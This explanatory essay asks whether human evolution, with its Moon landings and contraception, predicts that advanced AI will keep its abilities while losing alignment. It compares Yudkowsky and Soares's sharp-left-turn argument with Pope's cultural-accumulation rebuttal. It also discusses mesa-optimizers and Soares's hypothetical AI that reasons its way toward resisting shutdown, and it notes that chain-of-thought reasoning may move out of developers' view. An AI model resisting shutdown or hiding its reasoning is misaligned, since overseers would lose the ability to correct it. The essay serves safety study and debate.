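# Did learning within a lifetime let human ability escape natural selection, and could the same happen in AI?

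## How selection, lifetime learning and culture each store information

Humans landed on the Moon in 1969, although skill at rocket engineering had never helped their ancestors leave more children. Many people in the same societies use contraception, although natural selection, the spread of inherited traits that help their carriers leave descendants, has favoured having offspring for as long as life has existed. Both facts raise the question of how selection, which slowly shaped the human brain, relates to learning and culture, the faster processes that brains make possible. The question matters to AI safety because training shapes an AI model from outside, somewhat as selection shaped people. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) cites both the Moon landings and contraception as a warning. Other researchers think the comparison is misleading.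 Much of the disagreement is about what each process changes, where it stores the results and how long it takes.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection stores information in DNA. Mutations and the reshuffling of parental genes make individuals differ, and gene variants that help their carriers leave more surviving descendants become more common. Offspring inherit these variants but none of their parents' experience. The human genome has about three billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and can hold at most about a gigabyte, according to *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019). Zador stresses that the genome contains rules by which a brain wires itself rather than a complete wiring diagram. Such rules can still produce detailed behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows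 of different length and complexity, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

One cycle of selection takes a generation. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) used DNA to estimate how long a generation has been. The mix of new mutations a child carries varies with the parents' ages, so the researchers measured that relation in 1,247 Icelandic families and applied it to 25.3 million genetic variants of known approximate age. The estimated average was 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4. A single generation usually changes how common each variant is only slightly, and a complex adaptation takes a great many generations.

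Biologists call the quantity that selection tends to increase *inclusive genetic fitness*: how well an individual's genes spread, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, give it as a formula. An individual that shows a trait more strongly than the population average, by an amount Δz, has inclusive fitness

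W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here w̄ is the average reproductive success in the population, β₀ is the effect of the trait on the individual's own reproductive success, and β₁ is its effect on that of a social partner. The factor r is relatedness, which is one-half for siblings and one-eighth for cousins. If helping reduces the helper's offspring by c and increases the partner's by b, then β₀ is −c and β₁ is b, and selection favours helping when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. For example, selection favours giving up one child if this lets a sibling raise more than two extra. Offspring that a parent gains through a relative's unusual helpfulness are credited to that relative, so that no child is counted twice.

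Selection has no aim. Wild and West call it a useful approximation to say that organisms come to appear "as if" designed to maximize fitness. A bird can feed its chicks without any notion of relatedness. Contraception goes against selection only when it lowers total inclusive fitness. A couple who space their births and raise all their children may lose no fitness, while a couple who have no children and don't help their nieces and nephews instead lose nearly all of it.

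### Learning within a lifetime

An animal keeps one genome for life, but its brain goes on changing. *Within-lifetime learning* covers all changes in an individual's knowledge, skills and wants between birth and death. The individual's actions, perceptions and expectations vary, and the ones that experience strengthens persist, stored mainly in synapses, the connections between neurons. This cycle can take a second, as when one burn teaches a child about stoves, or years, as when a child learns a first language.

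Genes and experience both shape what an animal learns. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, certain cells in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, begin to fire at particular places. According to Zador, the genome supplies the tendency to form these cells, and experience supplies the map of which cell fires where, which changes with every new environment. The genome also builds *innate rewards*, signals such as sweetness or pain that reinforce or discourage what the brain does. Through these signals, selection influences what an animal learns without any access to the events of that animal's life.

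Animals are at a disadvantage while they are still learning, which helps to explain why so much behaviour is innate. Zador imagines two species with the same mature performance, one of which reaches 98 per cent of it at birth while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. Other things being equal, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better mature performance. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. This is a thought experiment, and the real balance between innate and learned behaviour differs between species. Even on Zador's view, humans are an outlier, since they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

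### Culture

What an individual has learned disappears at death unless others have learned it too. *Culture* is the knowledge, skill and habit that individuals acquire from one another through imitation, teaching and language. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) describes it as an inheritance system that parallels the genetic one and interacts with it. Some cultural variation is deliberate, because people alter a technique and pass on the new version, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Genes pass only from parent to child, but knowledge can also come from unrelated elders or contemporaries, so a technique can spread through a population within a single generation. Culture is stored in many brains, in the objects people make and, later, in the texts they write. Researchers call it *cumulative culture* when successive generations improve on what they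 received until no individual could have invented the result alone.

A cultural cycle can be as short as the time one person needs to copy another, but culture may not always change faster than bodies do. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from year to year. To compare the two more broadly, Perreault collected 573 rates of change in archaeological artefacts, such as the length of projectile points and the thickness of pots, and 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. He corrected for change looking faster over short intervals, which happens partly because reversals cancel out over long ones. After the correction, a typical artefact dimension changed by about 2.2 per cent in a year and a typical animal dimension by about 1.4 per cent. Over a thousand years the figures were roughly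 42 and 6 per cent.

Perreault's measurements are good evidence that culture changes faster than genes, but weaker evidence about ability. They are measurements of size, and a change in size, such as a pot becoming thinner, does not necessarily make an object better.

### The human surge, counted in generations

Dividing the dates of a few milestones by the length of a generation gives a sense of how little time selection had.

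| Milestone | Approximate years ago | Approximate generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known stone tools | 3,300,000 | 132,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 11,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 450 |
| Writing | 5,300 | 200 |
| Industry | 250 | 9 |
| First Moon landing | 57 | 2 |

The count for stone tools assumes 25 years per generation, the median for great apes and humans in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022). The other rows use the 26.9 years of Wang and colleagues. The two oldest dates are uncertain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) describes flaked tools older than 3.3 million years as likely, and *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026) dates the first fossils that arguably resemble our species to between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago.

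For most of those generations technology hardly changed. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for breaks in the African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill, and found none between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. They think social learning is the most likely reason, though their dates cannot rule out repeated reinvention. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (2023) points out that the tools still stayed very primitive for well over a million years, with no sign of step-by-step improvement. The period from the first farms to the Moon landing spans about 450 generations, a third of one per cent of the total. With a shorter generation of 20 years, the number would be 600 and the proportion much the same.

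### How developers train AI models

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, usually by *gradient descent*. The training software measures the error in the network's output with a function called the loss, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this many times.

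*Pretraining* is the first long phase in building a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in huge quantities of text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand.

*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and each attempt receives a score called the reward. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

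*In-context learning* does not change a model's weights. If the input contains a few sentences in an invented code, each with its translation, the model may translate the next one correctly, because earlier text affects how it processes later text. What it learns this way is lost when the examples leave its input, unless someone saves it elsewhere.

In animals, "learning" refers only to what happens during life, but in neural networks it covers every change to the weights. Zador therefore argues that training a network does what evolution and experience do together in animals. He suggests that supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct label, could about as accurately (or inaccurately) be called "supervised evolution". If he is right, no phase of AI training corresponds neatly to selection alone or to a lifetime alone, and anyone who draws the comparison has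 to choose which phase to match with which process.

### Outer loops, inner loops and supervision

Zador describes two nested processes in animals, an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning, and the terms also apply to machines. An *outer loop* is the slow process that shapes a learner from outside, such as natural selection in biology or gradient descent during pretraining in AI. An *inner loop* is a faster process of improvement within the learner the outer loop produced, as when a child learns to talk or a language model works out an unfamiliar code from its input.

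Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, draws a similar but broader distinction between outer and inner algorithms. In his example, a learning algorithm edits a program that plays Pac-Man, much as evolution edited the brain. The Pac-Man player is an inner algorithm even if it only turns pixels into moves and doesn't improve as it plays, but in that case it contains no inner loop. A brain does contain an inner loop, because it keeps improving after selection has shaped it.

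*Supervision* means that the outer loop corrects an inner loop while the inner loop is still running. The term does not refer to the labels used in supervised learning. A developer supervises an AI agent in this sense by stopping it partway through a long task, scoring its work so far and updating its weights before it continues. Biological examples are harder to find because selection acts through births and deaths, so it cannot correct a learner during a lesson. Innate reward comes closest. For example, pain corrects a child when she touches a hot stove, but selection shaped that response long before her birth and cannot revise it during her life. Accounts of the human case differ partly on whether such a correction, prepared in advance, counts as supervision. Culture complicates the question further because it is an inner loop that continues after each learner dies.

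### The speed question and the motives question

Writers on AI often mention the Moon landing and contraception together, and they tend to use one phrase for both. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term *sharp left turn* for a rapid gain in an AI's general ability during which its alignment (roughly, its disposition to act as its developers intend) fails to carry over. The term combines a claim about speed with a claim about motives, which need separate explanations.

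The speed question is why human ability grew so fast. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) sets out to rebut one explanation, that evolution built an inner process much faster than itself and that this process produced far greater gains than evolution had put into people directly. An adequate answer has to explain both the long plateau in stone tools and the rapid growth of the last 450 generations.

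The motives question is why human wants did not come to track inclusive fitness. People want food, sex, status and the company of their children, but hardly anyone wants copies of their own genes as such. An answer has to explain why selection left people with these wants, and why the wants lead so many people in modern conditions to have few children or none.

Human ability could have surged without human behavior ceasing to serve reproduction, or the reverse could have happened. Sea turtles have had no surge in ability, yet street lamps draw new hatchlings inland, away from the water, because their inherited tendency to head for the brighter horizon no longer serves them on a lit coast. One can also imagine a people who invented farming, writing and rockets and used them all to raise as many descendants as possible. Evidence about ability may also have no bearing on motives, and vice versa.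 Perreault's rates of change are evidence about speed, while the number of couples who choose to remain childless is evidence about motives.

When circumstances change within a few generations, selection has little time to adjust what people want, so a good answer to the speed question might also partly answer the motives question. It is unlikely to answer it fully, because even if selection had been given more time and had produced people who disliked contraception or longed for large families, they would still not have wanted genetic fitness itself.

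## The view that human abilities generalized beyond selection and its goal did not

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give one answer to both the speed question and the motives question. In their view, selection happened to produce minds with a general ability to solve problems, and that ability kept working in conditions very unlike the ones that shaped it. People's desires matched fitness only in ancestral conditions, so they stopped matching it when technology changed those conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar to happen with AI.

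The part about motives has roots in evolutionary psychology. According to a reader's comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that people and animals try to maximize fitness in the late 1980s. They proposed that a mind contains many separate adaptations, each for dealing with something that tended to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. Yudkowsky took the same position in an early essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds, for example, suit a world of apples, roast rabbit and frequent hunger, but people now have cheap chocolate.

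### The argument in premises

The full argument draws on *AGI Ruin*, on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* and on the post about the sharp left turn, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Put as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced minds whose abilities extend to problems that selection never posed, such as reaching the Moon.
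3. Those minds do not pursue fitness. They want things that went with fitness in ancestral conditions.
4. The difference mattered little until human ability had grown a great deal, and then it became large in a short time.
5. This happened for a general reason. Mistaken ways of finding things out lead to failure in any domain, whereas a goal can suit the training conditions perfectly and be the wrong goal everywhere else.
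6. Gradient descent resembles selection in the respects that matter, because it too adjusts a system according to a score without specifying what the system will want.
7. An AI that training makes generally capable will therefore probably keep its abilities in new conditions and lose the alignment it seemed to have.

Soares argues mainly through thought experiments that people do not pursue fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that do the same job for your genes more efficiently. In another, you could die now and have your atoms rebuilt into something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximizer would accept both offers, but hardly any real person would. Many people care deeply about having children, and *Some humans are fitness maximizers* argues that at least some of them do pursue fitness. But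 Soares points out that parents would go on loving children who somehow gave up their genomes. A reply to the rebuttal adds that selection may have produced parental love because it spread genes, but that does not make spreading genes the parent's own reason.

Soares hopes that this much is uncontroversial. He distinguishes it from the stronger claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances often lead to very different actions when pursued to the extreme. He considers the reply that an AI surrounded by other agents might acquire honesty and fairness for the same reasons people did, and calls it wishful thinking. He leaves the argument for another occasion, so the stronger claim is much less secure than the weaker one.

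The timing in the fourth premise comes from Yudkowsky. He describes a human "takeoff" of about 50,000 years, with farming some 40,000 years in, and observes that even farming did not break the link with fitness. The break came later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst. If AI follows the same pattern, tests on weaker systems will give reassuring results that do not hold for stronger ones. But the burst was fast only compared with selection. It lasted several human lifetimes, so a supervisor who could revise human motives every year would have had plenty of chances to respond. The warning therefore depends on how quickly an AI's abilities grow compared with how quickly its developers can notice and correct a problem.

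### Why errors of belief and errors of goal differ

Yudkowsky explains the divergence by arguing that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but has no comparable effect on goals. For example, one ancestral forager might want healthy descendants while another just likes sweet food. Where ripe fruit is the only sweet food, they climb the same trees and eat the same fruit, so selection favours neither. But if they both eat a poisonous berry because they believe it is safe, both fall ill despite their different goals.

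Suppose both foragers lived in a city whose shops sell drinks containing sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. The first would have no use for the drinks. The second would enjoy them, and nothing would go wrong by her own standards to make her revise what she likes. But a false belief about the bus timetable would make either of them miss the bus. Accurate beliefs help with nearly every goal, so people have their own reasons to correct their beliefs, even in surroundings selection never prepared them for. As Soares remarks, clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they do not try to replace their love of good meals with calculations about reproduction.

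Selection penalizes a goal that leads to fewer descendants, but only by gradually changing the gene pool, which gives the person who has the goal no reason to give it up. A developer can act sooner, by noticing an unwanted goal and training against it. The asymmetry between abilities and goals is therefore strongest in situations that training did not include, or where the developer cannot tell good behaviour from bad.

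Soares also argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, much as the same arithmetic applies to anyone's bag of apples. He therefore pictures general ability as an "attractor well" that almost any sufficiently hard training will eventually lead into. On this view, the well does not determine what the system uses that ability for. Yudkowsky similarly attributes general intelligence to a fairly simple core structure and sees no such core for alignment.

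On this view, growing ability can also undermine alignment that seemed sound. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The company takes this as proof that the AI will accept being shut down. Once the AI can plan well enough, it works out that staying on would help it achieve more of almost any goal, and this reasoning conflicts with its trained acceptance of shutdown.

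A commenter on Soares's post questions whether accurate scientific thinking and the consistent pursuit of goals must arrive together. The two may depend on different structures, and an AI could become a superb scientist long before it resisted shutdown. Even a deep connection between them would not settle the timing. Matter and energy are equivalent, but someone who learned this before the industrial revolution should not have concluded that plentiful energy would soon let people create plentiful matter, because creating even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Soares says that he is summarizing his position on the sharp left turn rather than arguing for it, and his post does not estimate how much scientific ability an AI would need before it pursued goals consistently.

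### Where the argument needs an inner optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gave the idea a technical vocabulary. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A *base optimizer*, such as gradient descent, searches for a model that performs well on a base objective. If that model is itself an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its own objective may differ from the base objective. In the paper's biological example, natural selection is the base optimizer and humans are the mesa-optimizers.

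They illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The two functions always give the same score in the training mazes, so the score can't be used to tell which one the agent has learned. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may navigate expertly to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

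Part of the evolution argument does not require a mesa-optimizer. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards street lamps without comparing plans, and taste buds respond to sucralose without having an objective. These cases show that a tendency can outlast the conditions that made it useful. The claim that a system could capably pursue the wrong goal does require a mesa-optimizer. People invented contraceptives by working out how to get what they wanted, and the prediction that an AI will resist shutdown likewise depends on the AI weighing the consequences of being switched off.

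Humans do not fit the strict definition well. If a person has many separate adaptations that control behaviour in different circumstances, there may be no single objective for the search to serve. The argument can still work with a looser definition, such as flexible planning on behalf of several wants, but its forecast becomes less definite. Several competing wants do not push behaviour to extremes as reliably as one objective does, and Soares's stronger claim depends on those extremes.

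A mesa-optimizer may never improve as it runs, like the Pac-Man player in Byrnes's example, so it doesn't have to contain an inner loop. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of the surge in human ability requires improvement as well as search, because people with much the same brains used stone tools and later built rockets.

### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They make the argument in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", which also covers how gradient descent differs from natural selection, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*. A Bucknell University course post retells one story from the book, in which an alien who knows how ancestral humans lived tries to guess their descendants' favorite food and never thinks of ice cream. SuperSummary's study guide to the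 book lists sucralose and the peacock's tail among the other examples.

*AGI Ruin* had stressed how late and how suddenly human wants diverged from fitness. The ice cream story instead illustrates that even an observer who knows exactly what a process selects for may be unable to predict what the resulting creatures will want. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), an earlier fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist disputes a similar claim, arguing that aliens watching ancestral humans could have predicted that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequency of their genes. Both claims can be right, since the aliens could foresee a liking for something sweet and fatty without foreseeing ice cream. For AI safety, the question is whether developers can predict a system's wants in enough detail to rule out the dangerous ones, and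 a broad forecast like the optimist's might not be enough.

### Evolution has no goal to betray

Some critics object to the first premise, arguing that selection has no goal for people to depart from. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in his early essay *An Alien God*, where he denies that any single Evolution directs nature. Genes for catching rabbits spread among foxes and genes for escaping foxes spread among rabbits, with no common purpose. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala calls the statement that evolution optimized humans for fitness a technically incorrect shorthand.

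Soares accepts that evolution cannot want anything, but he is not reassured, because an advanced AI might examine its developers' muddled and conflicting wishes and conclude that they had no clear goal either. A reader who replied to Sotala's post also concedes that it is sloppy to speak of evolution wanting things, but still considers selection a reasonable analogy. Neither selection nor gradient descent wants anything, but the argument only requires that each favours some systems over others according to a measurable result, which is the number of descendants for selection and the loss for gradient descent.

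The objection is stronger against the words "one criterion". The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that a farmer's cows could be described as bred for fitness, since the farmer lets the best milkers reproduce, but everyone says they are bred for milk. By that standard, selection shaped people to find food, attract mates, make allies and avoid disease. People still want most of those things, so selection largely got what it selected for. How badly the human case turned out therefore depends on which description it is measured against. (Others, including *Evolution Solved Alignment*, measure it by the number of people alive and judge it a success.) The choice is less arbitrary in AI because developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and a model can score well without doing what they meant.

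### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Developers choose their training data and what to reward, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. In this respect training looks more like breeding dogs or cattle, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks breeding basically works, because people wanted loyal dogs and meaty livestock and got them. If breeders kept selecting dogs for friendliness as well as intelligence, she would expect the dogs to stay roughly friendly even after they became smarter than their owners.

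The pessimist answers with two breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting insects for small subpopulations was expected to produce restrained reproduction, but it produced insects that ate larvae. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. A hen can be the top layer in her coop either by laying more eggs or by making the others lay fewer, so this selection favours both. The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection favours.

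She also argues that gradient descent gives developers finer control than any breeder has. Breeding mostly rearranges traits that a population already has, and nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Selection provides little feedback beyond which genes spread, while pretraining compares a model's output with the right answer billions of times, which leaves far less room for unexpected solutions. This is a good reason to doubt that gradient descent resembles selection in every important way. It applies less well to reinforcement learning, where one score may cover a long attempt and many strategies can earn it, as with the hens.

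Neither side has a case that would settle the disagreement. Dogs are evidence that an outer loop, here selective breeding, can instil a chosen disposition. But every domesticated animal is less intelligent than its breeders, who can observe it closely and decline to breed from the dangerous ones. Dogs therefore don't test whether the disposition would survive a large jump in ability that put them beyond human control.

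### What one case can support

Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only case in which an outer loop has produced general intelligence, and urges readers to be suspicious of anyone who ignores it. He uses it, among other things, to refute the assumption that training a system hard on a simple criterion will make it want that criterion. One counterexample is enough for that, and even the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* calls the assumption "a really dumb idea". The claim that such a mismatch is likely, and not just possible, needs more support.

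Let p be the proportion of processes that produce a mind by selecting for some criterion in which the mind's goals diverge from that criterion. Someone who considers every value of p equally likely, and then observes one divergence, should estimate p at 2/3, but the 95 per cent range still runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent, with the confidence that ten earlier cases would justify, should move only to 18 per cent. After one observation, the estimate still depends mostly on a person's prior beliefs. The eight billion people now alive do not count as separate observations, because they share one evolutionary history.

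The calculation also depends on the assumption that AI training belongs in the same group as natural selection. Pope rejects this because he thinks the surge in human ability had a cause peculiar to evolution, and Byrnes prefers to compare training with learning in a single brain. The commenter who raised the question of timing also asks Soares whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence. If it does, there are billions more cases, and in many of them the child keeps much of what its parents tried to teach. The same commenter observes that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI and evolution, so the human example alone can't be used to distinguish promising methods from hopeless ones.

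One such difference may be that human ancestors had no concept of fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* Yudkowsky notes that brains have been able to represent natural selection for less than two centuries, so for nearly all of human history selection could not have tied people's desires to that concept. The text used to train language models, by contrast, contains human ideas of honesty and kindness throughout. This removes one obstacle to tying the models' goals to those ideas, though perhaps not the largest. Selection could have brought human desires much closer to fitness by producing an overriding desire for grandchildren, which requires no knowledge of biology, but it did not.

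An analogy also deserves more trust if it predicts other things correctly. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* collects some parallels. For instance, models trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs generally perform worse overall, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones where there are no antibiotics. These parallels concern the drawbacks of robustness and give little support to a forecast about goals.

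The argument therefore rests mostly on the asymmetry between beliefs and goals, which one could argue for without mentioning evolution. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he does not specify the thresholds. He also said in advance that language models that answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions would not reassure him. He argues that although chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, this is no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be any more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes.

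## The view that the human surge came from a flaw peculiar to evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, proposes a simpler cause for the surge in human ability than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He thinks it came from culture, which let each generation keep some of what the previous one had learned, rather than from a sudden new kind of mind. Before that, human ancestors learned a great deal during life, as other animals do, but almost all of it was lost when they died. AI training does not erase a model's learning like this, so Pope expects no similar jump in AI.

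### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope first describes one generation of an ordinary animal species. Its members together take many billions of small learning steps over their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. Only the slight change that selection has made to the species' genes passes to the next generation.

Humans differ in that each generation teaches its children a fraction of what it knows before it dies, so the children learn from better material than their parents had. Pope compares this to *knowledge distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Human brains were improving too, but smoothly, and he thinks this mattered little as long as death wiped out each lifetime's learning. Once culture could accumulate, the learning capacity that brains already had began to produce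 lasting gains.

Pope estimates how large the effect could be. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That comes to roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If only 1 in 10,000 of the things people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than selection. The ratio can be written as

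R = u × T × f × q

where u is the number of brain updates per second, T is the length of a generation in seconds, f is the fraction that culture keeps, and q is the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection.

Pope's result depends on setting q, the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection, to 1. He thinks the true value is probably higher, because the brain seems to learn by a better method than selection does. But it could be much lower. One brain update may only slightly strengthen the memory of a familiar street, while one generation of selection compares the survival and reproduction of a whole population. If a brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection, culture is still more than 100 times faster. If it is worth a hundred-thousandth, that advantage almost disappears. Counting bits of stored information would be fairer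 than counting updates.

The value of f is also a guess, and the formula doesn't easily explain the long plateau in stone tools. If early toolmakers passed on only one part in a million of what they learned, and q was 1, their culture should still have advanced more than 1,000 times faster than their genes. Yet their tools stayed very primitive for well over a million years. Pope could reply that f should include only knowledge that is new as well as lasting, since a child who copies a known way of striking flakes preserves a skill without adding to it. That would explain the plateau, but he would then have to explain why new knowledge began to accumulate so late. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, without a surge like the human one.

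Perreault's measurements show a much smaller gap, with artefacts changing about seven times as much as animal bodies over a thousand years. But they are measurements of size, not knowledge, so they neither refute nor support Pope's figure. Pope's basic argument needs only a large difference in speed, and the last 450 generations provide good evidence of that.

### Three conditions for a repeat

An AI model keeps what it has learned from one gradient descent update to the next. Developers also put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of tiny models. Pope therefore says that AI developers have already made the change that culture made for humans.

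AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little, because each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used a third as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of that work would make the newest run only a third larger.

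To get a sharp left turn from the same cause as the human one, he argues, a developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer whose loss function leaves out human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run without any supervision or limits from the outer optimizer.

In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain's learning process, which is driven by prediction errors and innate rewards. Neither is defined in terms of inclusive fitness. The brain takes about a billion learning steps for each step of natural selection, and selection does not stop a young person from learning habits that will leave her childless. Pope suggests that developers who worry they have built something similar by accident look for a part of the system that changes its parameters about a billion times more often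 than the outer optimizer does.

He illustrates the argument with exploding cars. Some engineers want to build stronger cars, and someone warns them that the cars may explode, because those of an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. They can now ignore the warning, since their own cars have no landmines. EVO-Inc.'s crash records might even mislead them into adding armour near the wheels, which would do nothing to stop a fuel tank catching fire. The analogy works if the landmines caused all the explosions, but if they caused only some, the engineers still have reason to inspect their fuel tanks.

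Pope cites GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as evidence that developers avoid evolution's mistake. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from trial models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its compute, and so avoided extensive tuning at full size. The discarded trial models correspond to animals whose learning is lost when they die. Pope doubts that all of this tuning used as much compute as the final run, so he thinks it left no huge amount of wasted compute that a later method could put to use.

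### The evidence from meta-learning

Pope's other evidence comes from *meta-learning*, in which developers train a network to learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML. One kind of task is to sort pictures into five categories after seeing a single labelled example of each. Starting from shared weights θ, the inner loop adapts the network to task i with one or a few steps of gradient descent:

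θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures how well each adapted network handles new examples from its task, and changes the starting weights to improve those results:

θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here α and β are the step sizes, and Lᵢ is the loss on task i. The next round of tasks starts from the new θ rather than from the adapted weights. MAML therefore resembles evolution as Pope describes it, since the outer loop shapes the learner's starting weights and discards what the learner then acquires.

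According to Pope, MAML used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one, and later work showed that removing all or nearly all of the inner loop made little difference. That later work was *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019). In their main experiments, the inner loop took five steps on each of four tasks, making 20 inner updates for every outer one. They then limited the inner loop to the network's final layer, a variant they called ANIL, and also tried removing the loop entirely. The table gives the percentage of pictures each version classified correctly in a standard five-category test.

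| Use of the inner loop | One example per category | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, in training and testing (MAML) | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Final layer only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Final layer in training, none in testing | 48.0 | 62.2 |
| None in training or testing | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| Untrained network, for comparison | 32.9 | 43.2 |

After training, the network worked without an inner loop because its earlier layers already picked out useful features of the pictures. But when Raghu and colleagues removed the inner loop during training too, accuracy fell sharply, and with five examples per category the network did no better than an untrained one. Pope's summary is therefore correct for testing but not for training. He also overstates how much compute is saved by removing the inner loop. If the inner loop had used at least ten times as much compute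 as the outer one, removing almost all of it, as ANIL does, should have made training more than ten times faster, but each training step became only 1.7 times faster.

The near-equal scores may also depend on testing the network with pictures like those it trained on. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method whose inner loop changes the earlier layers instead of the final one, outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test pictures come from a different collection. An inner loop that learns more can thus help in unfamiliar conditions, which matter most in the debate about evolution.

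MAML still supports Pope on scale. Its twenty inner updates for each outer one are far fewer than a billion, and researchers continue to use short inner loops. The experiments in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) use a single inner step per task. But these networks are small, so they show little about in-context learning in large language models.

### Reinforcement learning since 2025

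Pope wrote his essay before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. A commenter on the essay asked whether extremely long chains of thought now come close to meeting his three conditions.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one attempt at a hard task before its weights change. If each token counts as a step of inner learning, there are 100,000 inner steps for every outer one. That is 5,000 times the ratio in the MAML experiments, but about 12,000 times smaller than Pope's figure for the brain. By Pope's test the ratio is zero, because the model's weights stay fixed throughout the attempt. Whether the reasoning should count as inner learning depends on how much a model can learn in context.

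Another reader replied that training can use the contents of a chain of thought, while natural selection cannot use what an animal experienced. The model also keeps what it has learned from one attempt to the next, including what it has picked up about human values. But the reader expected developers to lose some access to the contents of the chain of thought, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every kind of reasoning.

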